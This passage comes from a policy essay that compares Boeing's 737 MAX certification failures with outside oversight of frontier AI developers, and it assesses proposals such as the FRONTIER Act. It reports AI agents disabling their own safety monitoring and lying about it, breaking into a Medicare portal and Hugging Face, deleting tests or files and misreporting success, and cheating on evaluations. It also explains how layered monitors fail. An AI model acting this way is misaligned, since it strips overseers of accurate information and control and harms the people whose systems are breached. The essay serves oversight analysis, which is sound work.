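### The maker decides what counts as new

Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which reduced the scrutiny MCAS received. AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had, because in most places nobody reviews how they classify their models.

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get one. That may well have been fair, since OpenAI already had more capable models. But OpenAI made the judgement alone, and readers who doubted it had no safety report to check.

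AI laws leave companies some of the same room to judge whether a change is large enough to trigger legal obligations. California requires a report on a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one, and the developer is the first to judge whether a modification is substantial. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* points to a similar gap in the EU's AI Act. When a company builds someone else's model into its own product, the act doesn't make clear how much the company can change the model before it takes on legal obligations. Aviation regulators have argued for years over when a change to an aircraft is "significant" or "substantial", even though they, rather than manufacturers, make the final decision.

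Outdated assessments are probably a worse problem for AI because models change so often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company adjusts the model or the software around it. They want each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Under such a rule, Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS would have lapsed when Boeing expanded the system.

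The GPT-4.1 case documents the practice but not any harm from it. No published minutes from an AI company show staff discussing the use of labels to escape testing, as Boeing's staff did with MCAS, so the claim that developers do this is unsupported.

### A safeguard that depends on people

Boeing assumed that pilots would stop an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds, and it never tested them with all the alarms a faulty sensor would set off. AI developers also rely on people to respond to failures, such as security staff who are alerted when an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) misbehaves.

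In October 2026 OpenAI described two incidents in which agents weakened its internal safety monitoring during ordinary work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), each agent considered whether to preserve the safeguard, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One falsely told the user it had not done so.

The problem in both incidents was a lack of reliable information, not a slow reaction. Nobody can respond to an alert that never arrives, and a user who asks the agent what happened may get a false answer. The MAX crews had almost the opposite problem, with several alarms going off at once. In the AI incidents and on the MAX, the safeguard depended on a well-informed person, but the system had made that person less well informed.

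People also can't watch everything an AI company's agents do. In 2026, OpenAI searched billions of agent runs for past incidents. At one second per run, reviewing one billion would take a person about 32 years without sleep. Human oversight therefore depends on software to flag the few runs worth a look, and on someone acting on those flags. OpenAI's target of an alert within 30 minutes covers the flagging but not the response.

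OpenAI replied that it was making its monitoring harder for models to disable and developing tests of whether they tend to evade it. It said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. Whether the agents meant harm matters little for the comparison with the 737 MAX, since MCAS had no motives.

The parallel is plausible but not documented, because the incidents show that a human safeguard failed but don't show whether OpenAI had tested it. A developer could test such a safeguard by staging a realistic incident without warning, as in a simulator session, and timing how long a person takes to step in. The results, including the slowest responses, would be better evidence than a description of the monitoring.

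### Summaries in place of analysis

The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment for MCAS, while the important assumptions stayed in the company's papers. Most outsiders who assess AI models get less. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products anyone can use. Public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under a private contract, and they can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessors publish.

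Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A detailed account of how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon could help that person, and developers already leave such details out of their reports. Brundage and colleagues want much deeper access for auditors but still think a lot should stay confidential. The need for confidentiality is a reason not to publish the analysis, but a weak reason to keep it from a vetted reviewer. The FAA's engineers routinely handle manufacturers' trade secrets.

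METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are the best counterexample to this parallel, since someone who had read only the public text probably would not have raised METR's disagreement with the company over the August 2026 report. The parallel still counts as documented, because access like METR's is unusual and Anthropic could have refused it.

### Pressure on the people who assess

Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39 percent of Boeing's authorized representatives perceived undue pressure and 29 percent feared consequences for reporting concerns. No comparable survey of AI companies' safety staff seems to be public, so evidence about whether they face similar pressure comes mostly from former employees.

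Barkett and colleagues cite resignations by safety and governance researchers between 2024 and 2026. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, said when he left in 2024 that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Barkett and colleagues say several of these accounts describe a drift in which standards eroded as one release after another caused no visible harm. Brundage and colleagues also describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date.

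This testimony deserves weight because it comes from people who saw the work and gave up good jobs. But the sample is skewed, since staff who think the process works have no reason to resign over it. Barkett and colleagues concede that the departures would also fit companies learning and adapting under difficult conditions.

The evidence about outside testers is more direct, because some of them told Axios that they are getting less time with models and need to stay on good terms with the companies. A Boeing representative could at least point to a legal duty to the FAA, while a tester who fears losing access has at most a contract.

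The companies can answer that they sometimes put safety first. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed" for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Within two weeks it had paused training of its most advanced models and given up releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. These expensive decisions are good evidence that OpenAI's assessors can stop a launch, which Boeing's representatives never did with the MAX. But OpenAI was also admitting that the industry had been scaling at maximum speed until then.

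### Too few experts on the outside

Boeing's certification unit had more members than the whole FAA service that approved its designs. Stubblefield's *Boeing 737 Max* (2026), a University of Michigan case study that applies lessons from the crashes to nuclear power, calls the underlying problem an "expertise gap". An industry innovates faster than its regulator can follow, and the regulator then delegates parts of its job to the industry. Barkett and colleagues think AI has an extreme form of this problem, because people gain the expertise to evaluate frontier models by building them. They think each year of progress widens the gap between what developers can assess and what anyone else can.

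Freedman and Hadfield agree that most of the expertise is inside the companies. But they argue that the evaluation groups METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, along with cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms, already have much of the talent needed, and that nobody requires or rewards its use. They are promoting a bill that would require or reward it, which gives them a reason to be optimistic about the supply of outside expertise.

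On present evidence, Freedman and Hadfield seem closer to the truth. METR understood Anthropic's reasoning well enough to dispute it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has far fewer models to examine than the FAA has approvals to handle. Outside assessors lack time and access at least as much as they lack staff.

This could change quickly if developers release more models or the models get harder to test, because the institute would then have too few engineers. Brundage and colleagues note that government agencies struggle to match private salaries. The parallel is therefore plausible, but the stronger claim that outsiders can't understand the analysis even when they see it is unsupported.

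### Following the rule

Boeing and the FAA followed the certification process and still approved a dangerous design. Barkett and colleagues regard this as the central danger for AI companies, which could drift towards disaster even while completing every test in their own policies.

The closest parallel is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said the update had done well in its standard tests and in trials with users, though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests it used to decide on launches measured flattery, and it released the update on the basis of the positive results. OpenAI has since said that it gives testers' impressions more weight. The stakes were much lower than in an aircraft, but OpenAI made a similar mistake by relying on tests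 that covered only the problems someone had anticipated.

A more serious but less clear example is from June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, this happened during training on a model for internal use, which didn't have the safeguards of its public products. That would be consistent with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards for a "High" capability only before release. An agent with internet access can do damage before it is released, so a company could follow that rule and still leave the risk in place. Nothing public shows that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way, though, and the company may simply have misjudged what the model would do.

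Barkett and colleagues propose a test to distinguish drift from honest learning. A company that is learning would be expected to change its safety policies when new safety information comes in, while one that is drifting would be expected to loosen them when competitors move. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause and gave competition as a reason, which suggests drift. OpenAI tightened its monitoring of models in training the same year, after the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests learning. Two changes can't settle the matter, but the revision histories are public, so someone could classify every change by what prompted it.

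OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against this parallel, because the company seems to have acted on concerns that its published thresholds don't cover. An organisation that had stopped asking whether its product was safe would probably have released the model. Taken together, this decision and the GPT-4o episode leave the parallel plausible but unproven.

### Known problems, reported late

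Boeing knew for more than a year that a cockpit alert didn't work on most MAX aircraft before it told the FAA or the airlines. OpenAI's Medicare breach is the clearest AI counterpart, because the Australian government has released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after the search through billions of past runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody there read the message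 for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, and Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not noticed the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew and had not told Australia |
| 10 to 23 September | 13 days | The government had the email and had not told the public |

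Only the middle period resembles the Boeing case, though it was much shorter, and OpenAI did come forward. Albanese still said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The consequences were mild, and OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. But the agency had to take that largely on trust at first, because the company whose agent broke in also held the records of what the agent had done.

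OpenAI apologised and wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it "should have handled our response better". It promised stronger safeguards and help with the country's cyber defences. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, although Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, noted that the chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. Albanese called the company constructive and open in its dealings with the government after the breach came out.

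Anthropic also found its own models' intrusions months late. Freedman and Hadfield note that the models had stolen data in one case and planted malware in another. On 16 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving its agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not find or disclose them until months afterwards. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June.

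Those cases are public because OpenAI chose to publish them. On 16 September, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a voluntary system for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. The system covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. The first six reports included cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing an internal process for staff to report safety problems.

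This is more candour than Boeing showed about MCAS. The 19 cases should not be held against OpenAI as a measure of how dangerous its models are, because a rival that looked less hard, or published less, would appear safer. That is also the weakness of a voluntary system, since the company that reports most gets bad headlines for it and can stop reporting whenever it likes.

A legal deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only part of the delay, because nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach for the first 54 days. If California's deadline of 15 days after discovery had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by about 27 August, two weeks before it did. But it is unclear whether the breach would have met the rule's definition, and the rule sends reports to state officials, not to the foreign government whose system the agent broke into.

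## Where does the comparison between aircraft and AI models break down?

Boeing and the AI companies are alike mostly in how they behave when they judge their own products under pressure. Their products have much less in common. Some of the differences make outside checks on AI more urgent, a few make them less urgent, and others suggest that AI needs a different kind of check from the one the FAA performs.

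### Compliance with what?

Boeing's representatives judged a design against written regulations and numerical limits on dangerous failures. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025), the aviation software standard, DO-178C, also requires manufacturers to document software throughout its life so that the FAA and EASA can trace and audit the work.

AI evaluators have few agreed standards to refer to. Brundage and colleagues report that organisations differ substantially over what counts as a dangerous capability or an acceptable risk, and often leave the criteria for passing a test unstated. Britain's AI Security Institute wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), but it isn't seeking to make that practice compulsory.

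A good reason not to copy the type certificate yet is that an official who certified a model today would be confirming either that the company had kept its own promises or that the official personally thought the model safe. Because a company can pass the first test by promising almost nothing, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against the industry's best practice as well as their own promises.

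The 737 MAX also shows a drawback of settled rules. Boeing could take its assumption that pilots would react within four seconds from FAA guidance without testing it. An AI evaluator has no such official figure and has to justify its assumptions with evidence. The lack of standards is therefore a poor excuse for doing without outside assessors, though companies could fairly complain that they don't know in advance what will satisfy those assessors.

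Aviation's numerical targets would be especially hard to copy. Engineers can't run enough tests to show that a failure happens no more than once in a billion flight hours, so they calculate its rate from the failure rates of separate parts. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

AI developers also stack safeguards, but they can't safely multiply the safeguards' failure probabilities together as aircraft engineers do. Two monitors built on similar models may well fail to detect the same trick. Deliberate attackers make this worse because they adapt and find a way through the holes in each layer of defence, as Brundage and colleagues note of cyberattacks. A claim that a model will cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion uses would mean very little at present.

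### A product that keeps changing

Boeing changed MCAS during development, but after the FAA certified the MAX, the software stayed the same until after the crashes. AI developers keep changing their models after release, and sometimes while outsiders are testing them. Brundage and colleagues cite cases where updates invalidated an evaluator's earlier results, and where providers switched to a weaker version at busy times without telling anyone. A new project, stampr-AI, tries to detect such changes from outside by checking a model's "fingerprint".

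Engineers can calculate the force a stabilizer will produce at a given angle and speed. AI developers train a model instead of specifying what it will do, so, as Kierans and colleagues point out, it may gain capabilities nobody foresaw, and people may use it in ways nobody planned.

An AI model can distort its own test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a task may seem to have a skill it lacks. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS were misleading because Boeing had left out the alarms, but MCAS could not look for flaws in the tests to exploit.

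Because of these differences, a certificate that stays valid until it is revoked is a bad fit for AI models. They favour checks that continue after release, done by people who read the records of what a model did instead of relying on its score.

AI models are easier to check than aircraft in one respect, because every copy of a model's weights is identical and none wears out. There is therefore little need for an equivalent of the airworthiness certificate issued to each aircraft. The closest equivalent to the bolts missing from the Alaska Airlines door plug is a safeguard that nobody switched on, such as the bioweapon classifiers that Anthropic left off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. An outsider with access to the company's systems could check that a safeguard is running even if they understood little about the model. This probably requires less new science than any other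 outside check.

A developer can also withdraw a model almost immediately if it runs on the developer's own servers. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days when it proved too flattering, whereas the 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months. For ordinary faults, this difference is a fair argument for lighter checks before release and closer monitoring afterwards.

The argument fails when the weights are public or stolen, because the developer can't recall the copies. Brundage and colleagues designed their audits for models whose weights stay private, and say that only part of the scheme applies to open ones. They sensibly point out that anyone can already examine an open model and that its safeguards work differently. But this leaves the releases that nobody can reverse largely outside one of the most detailed proposals for checking AI.

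### A short record

Regulators had decades of flights to learn from when they assessed the MAX. They could have known, for example, that birds and ground equipment damage angle-of-attack sensors fairly often. AISI dates only from 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers its first two years of research, on more than 30 frontier systems. The worst outcomes that developers plan for, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help, haven't happened, so there are no accident reports to study.

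Someone could take the lack of catastrophes as a reason to relax. A statistical rule of thumb shows how little it proves. After a number of trials with no failures, one can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about three divided by that number:

1,000 clean trials → a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000

OpenAI has searched billions of agent runs, and a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean three million failures per billion runs. The MAX also had a clean record for the 19 months between its certification and the Lion Air crash.

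Minor misbehaviour is much more common, and aviation investigators learn a lot from near-misses. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on a study of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions by the research group Transluce. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then said it had converted the tests. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so they may not be typical, but the study is an early version of the in-service reporting that is routine for airlines.

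AI companies could gather evidence from everyday use much faster than aviation did, because their models do so much work every day. But the companies hold nearly all of the records, which is a strong argument for giving outsiders access to them. Even with full access, outsiders would learn little about the rarest disasters, so auditors, like the companies, would have to rely on judgement to estimate catastrophic risk.

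### Harm before release

An airliner under development endangers its test pilots and anyone beneath it. Passengers aren't at risk until airlines begin flying it, so a certificate issued just before then is well timed. AI models can harm strangers earlier. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while being tested, and another broke into the Australian Medicare portal during training.

Developers may also use their best models internally for long periods before selling them, partly to speed up their own research. Kierans and colleagues warn that regulators can't see this use, and that people may supervise the work less and less as AI systems help build their successors. They want developers to document a model's intended capabilities and risks before training it, allow audits during development, and pause when an unexpected capability appears. AISI also says that risks now emerge earlier, during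 development.

These are good reasons for outside checks to start earlier, but testing is itself dangerous, even when outsiders do it. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond anything the task called for. Stokel-Walker identifies the models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it.

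AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October, it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design, and it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

An evaluator who runs a capable AI agent might put people in danger, unlike an FAA engineer who reads Boeing's analysis. Each additional tester of a dangerous model adds a site that has to be secured. This favours using a few well-protected testers, at least for the most capable models, or testing on the developer's premises. But testing there would give the developer more control over what testers see, and outside checks are supposed to reduce that dependence on the developer.

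### Whom the evaluator answers to

Unlike Boeing's authorized representatives, employees who evaluate models at an AI company usually have no legal duty to a regulator. Outside evaluators rarely have legal standing either, and according to Brundage and colleagues, regulators seldom see the terms of their contracts. Many evaluators have only days or a few weeks with a model, while certification in aviation takes months. Developers also often refuse to guarantee that they won't train on the test questions, and doing so could make those questions unreliable for testing the next model.

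Kierans and colleagues think the law already demands more of developers than this suggests. US courts judge negligence by what would have been reasonable, even if the whole industry does less. In 1932 a court found that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. A court could likewise hold an AI developer to a voluntary guide, such as the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

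The threat of lawsuits would give companies a reason to take voluntary standards seriously, and it needs no new law. But a court acts only after someone has been harmed and can show who caused it. Lawsuits would also be little help after a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

The lack of a legal duty is therefore a stronger argument for checkers whose position doesn't depend on the company's goodwill than for turning AI companies' own evaluators into official representatives. The 2016 concerns about MCAS didn't reach the FAA despite such a duty.

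### Airlines, pilots and crash investigators

*Loss of Oversight*, a report from AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides the oversight of AI into auditing a model before it is deployed, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents. In aviation, different organisations lead each of these. The FAA certifies the design, airlines and their crews see how it performs, and independent investigators examine the crashes. An AI developer does much of all three itself.

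| Party in aviation | Its part in the MAX case | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Bought and operated the aircraft, and could pass on crews' reports | Business customers, who seldom see detailed test results |
| Pilots | One Lion Air crew overcame the fault and landed safely | Users, mostly without training or a formal way to report problems |
| Foreign regulators | China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did | The European Commission, which can restrict a model, and AISI, which can't |
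| Accident investigators | Used flight recorders to trace what MCAS had done | No standing body with similar powers, and the developer usually holds the records |

The lack of independent investigators for AI incidents is probably the most serious gap. After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators could read the flight recorders for themselves, whereas Australian officials had to rely at first on OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach. An independent body with a right to see developers' records would be useful even if governments never agreed on how to approve a model before release.

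The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) fills part of the gap. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes independent tests of leading systems before and after deployment. The institute also works with security agencies on threats and with AI companies, which use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. That partnership is productive, but an accident investigator usually keeps more distance from the companies it investigates.

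### Cheap tests and harder oversight

AI also has outside testers, which aviation mostly lacks, because anyone with access to a released model can test it, whereas an outsider would have to buy an aircraft to test one. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Since September 2024 it has also run 19 public contests in which people try to break models, producing 8.5 million conversations.

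In a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios where an agent could, for example, tamper with the scoring or cross a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

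| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the leading models doesn't mean much. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between the top and bottom models, however, is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests under a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

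Outsiders can run released AI models and compare them, whereas nobody outside Boeing could have compared MCAS with a rival's software this way before the crashes. This weakens the comparison with the MAX, because an outsider who can run a model depends less on the developer's summary than the FAA did on Boeing's. A customer who cares about cheating can also choose a model that cheats less without waiting for a regulator.

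The tracker also includes tests of safeguards, which have to withstand repeated attacks. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attack will get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4 percent. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 50 times would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and getting an answer is far from making a weapon. Still, an evaluator of AI has to account for people trying to make the safeguards fail, whereas an aircraft sensor doesn't fail more often because somebody wants it to.

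AISI published a less encouraging finding the same week. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties of frontier models that let people catch an agent doing something undesirable. AISI's own tests of models before their release show that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

Both findings can be right. Gray Swan sets tasks where its researchers already know what cheating would look like, and counts how often it happens. Taylor and colleagues ask whether anyone would notice misconduct by an agent that works on its own for a long time. Outside tests may be getting cheaper and more numerous while what they can detect becomes a smaller part of the problem.

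The AISI result also affects how to read Gray Swan's scores. A score of 62.8 percent is solid evidence of a problem, because the researchers caught the model cheating. A score of 0.8 percent is good news but weaker evidence of honesty, since a model that hid its cheating well would also score low. There is no sign that GPT-6.2 Astra does this, but the test can't rule it out. The tracker also leaves out models that developers keep for internal use, because Gray Swan can't access them.

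### Whether another industry is a better guide

Because of these differences, some writers prefer to compare AI with another industry. Brundage and colleagues find useful lessons in several, including financial auditing. An auditor examines a company's confidential records and then tells the public whether its statements are credible and its internal controls work. In this comparison, a system card is like a company's accounts, and a developer's safeguards are like the company's internal controls.

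Financial auditing is a better precedent than aircraft certification for handling secrecy, and it doesn't require a government to approve each model. An auditor who compared Boeing's documents might well have noticed that the MCAS safety assessment didn't cover the final version of the system. But accountants have agreed standards to audit against, which AI lacks, and accurate accounts don't show that a business is sound. Auditors also have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about as much for consulting (27 million dollars) as for audits (25 million dollars). Brundage and colleagues conclude from this that auditors need protection from the influence of their clients' money, which was also a problem at Boeing.

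Medicines are a better comparison than aircraft for a product that its makers don't fully understand. Doctors can use a drug safely without fully knowing how it works, because trials have shown what it does to patients. *Certified Safe* cites lessons from the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to argue for approval before release. It argues that frontier developers build models in similar enough stages for a regulator to set checkpoints, and that requiring approval gives them a reason to share safety information they would otherwise keep to themselves.

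The comparison with drug trials is weaker because a trial measures the effect of a fixed dose on a defined group of patients, while a general-purpose model has no fixed use and may change the following week. A trial also can't reveal a disaster too rare to occur during it. Drug companies generally run their own trials, so a medicines regulator depends on the company's data much as the FAA depended on Boeing's.

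Kierans and colleagues call civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel. A reactor accident, like the worst AI accidents, could cause more damage than any company could pay for. Since 1957, the US Price-Anderson Act has limited the industry's liability for such accidents to the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar limit could persuade AI developers to accept strict safety standards in return. They would also hold AI companies liable for others' misuse of their models if the company's security was inadequate, as nuclear operators are for harm that third parties cause.

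Nuclear power fits the timing of AI risk better than aviation does, because the danger comes from running the plant, much as an AI company can cause harm by running a model before selling it. The regulator therefore has to watch the operator's daily work. The comparison is weaker on the science, because engineers know what a meltdown is and roughly what leads to one, while Kierans and colleagues accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison. A limit on liability also leaves the public to bear any damage above it, and nobody can say how large that damage would be for AI.

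Nuclear regulation has had a failure similar to the MAX. Researchers cited by Kierans and colleagues found that Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. A government that modeled its AI oversight on nuclear power would still need someone outside the company who was able and willing to notice problems missing from the paperwork.

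## Which forms of outside checking are proposed for AI, and how does aviation's record bear on them?

Proposals for outside checks on AI developers differ mainly in who would do the checking: a private firm with a government licence, an auditor or insurer under contract, a government institute, or a developer's own employee acting for a regulator. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers. A developer would choose and pay its verifier, much as Boeing chose and paid its representatives, but the verifier would report directly to the government.

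### Five conditions from the MAX case

The MAX case suggests five conditions for an outside check:

1. The checker does not depend on the developer. Boeing paid its representatives, and the 2024 expert panel found that managers could still punish them through pay.
2. The checker sees the underlying analysis. The FAA received Boeing's hazard assessment of MCAS only as a summary.
3. There are enough experts. Boeing's unit had more members than the FAA service that approved its designs.
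4. Anyone who finds a problem can tell the regulator without reprisal. A representative's worries about repeated MCAS activations never left Boeing.
5. The regulator decides what is new. Boeing presented MCAS as part of the existing speed trim system, and the FAA never opened an issue paper on it.

A checker that met all five could still have approved the MAX, because the FAA's guidance supported the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. The list also leaves out the power to stop a product, which the FAA always had and few AI proposals include in full.

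### Licensed private verifiers

Under Gillian Hadfield's proposal for licensed private oversight, which she calls "regulatory markets", the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the usual rationale, which is that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the labs do, and fixed rules can't keep pace with the technology. Private verifiers are supposed to be closer to the technology, and competition should keep their methods current. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar scheme, which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation.

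Competition could also make verifiers lenient, since their customers are the companies they judge. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". That would work well in a field with frequent accidents, because a lax verifier's clients would soon have more of them. But the concern here is a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so a government could license a lax verifier and a strict one for ten years and see the same clean record from both.

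Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. On 23 July the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, among others (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so the bill may still change in ways that matter here. The same day, three other members released the outline of a separate AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

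The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts its strictest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each must hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its safety policy, governance and safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model without human oversight.

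A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their methods for approval. Once hired, a verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, including those behind models the developer uses only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that response is enough.

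Simultaneous reporting is the part of the bill that best addresses the MAX case, in which a representative's concerns could stop at the unit's managers. A verifier must also report within seven days of determining that one of its earlier findings no longer holds. Under this rule, a verifier that had approved MCAS with a 0.6-degree limit and then learned that the limit was 2.5 degrees would have had a week to report that its finding no longer held.

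The verifier can't itself stop a release. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order.

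If a defect is serious but not imminently dangerous, the bill requires the developer to describe its response but doesn't clearly require a fix. Few people would have called MCAS an imminent danger before October 2018, so a verifier that had found the flaw under similar rules might only have been able to recommend a repair and publicise any refusal.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This exception gives verifiers a reason to report problems. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where a plaintiff has clear and convincing proof of wilful misconduct. A verifier would mainly fear losing its licence, which encourages strictness, and losing its client, which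 encourages leniency. The bill's section on verification doesn't prevent a developer from replacing a verifier it finds too strict, though the Under Secretary's rules on conflicts of interest might.

Developers in a lower tier, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would need only an annual audit of whether they followed their own safety policy. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the policies, which would limit a company's ability to make its audit easier by promising less.

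Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising legislative proposal so far because it can adapt and doesn't write technical standards into law. The MAX case supports him on this point, because the FAA kept its three-second allowance for a pilot's reaction after the conditions that had justified it were gone.

Critics object that the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, and the bill's backers are targeting these. Losing Illinois's law would weaken outside checking the most, because it requires independent audits, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes as its main distinguishing feature. In September the advocacy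 group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate to let states go further than federal law, to make audits compulsory, and to have the government rather than the companies set the standards.

### Audits with levels of assurance

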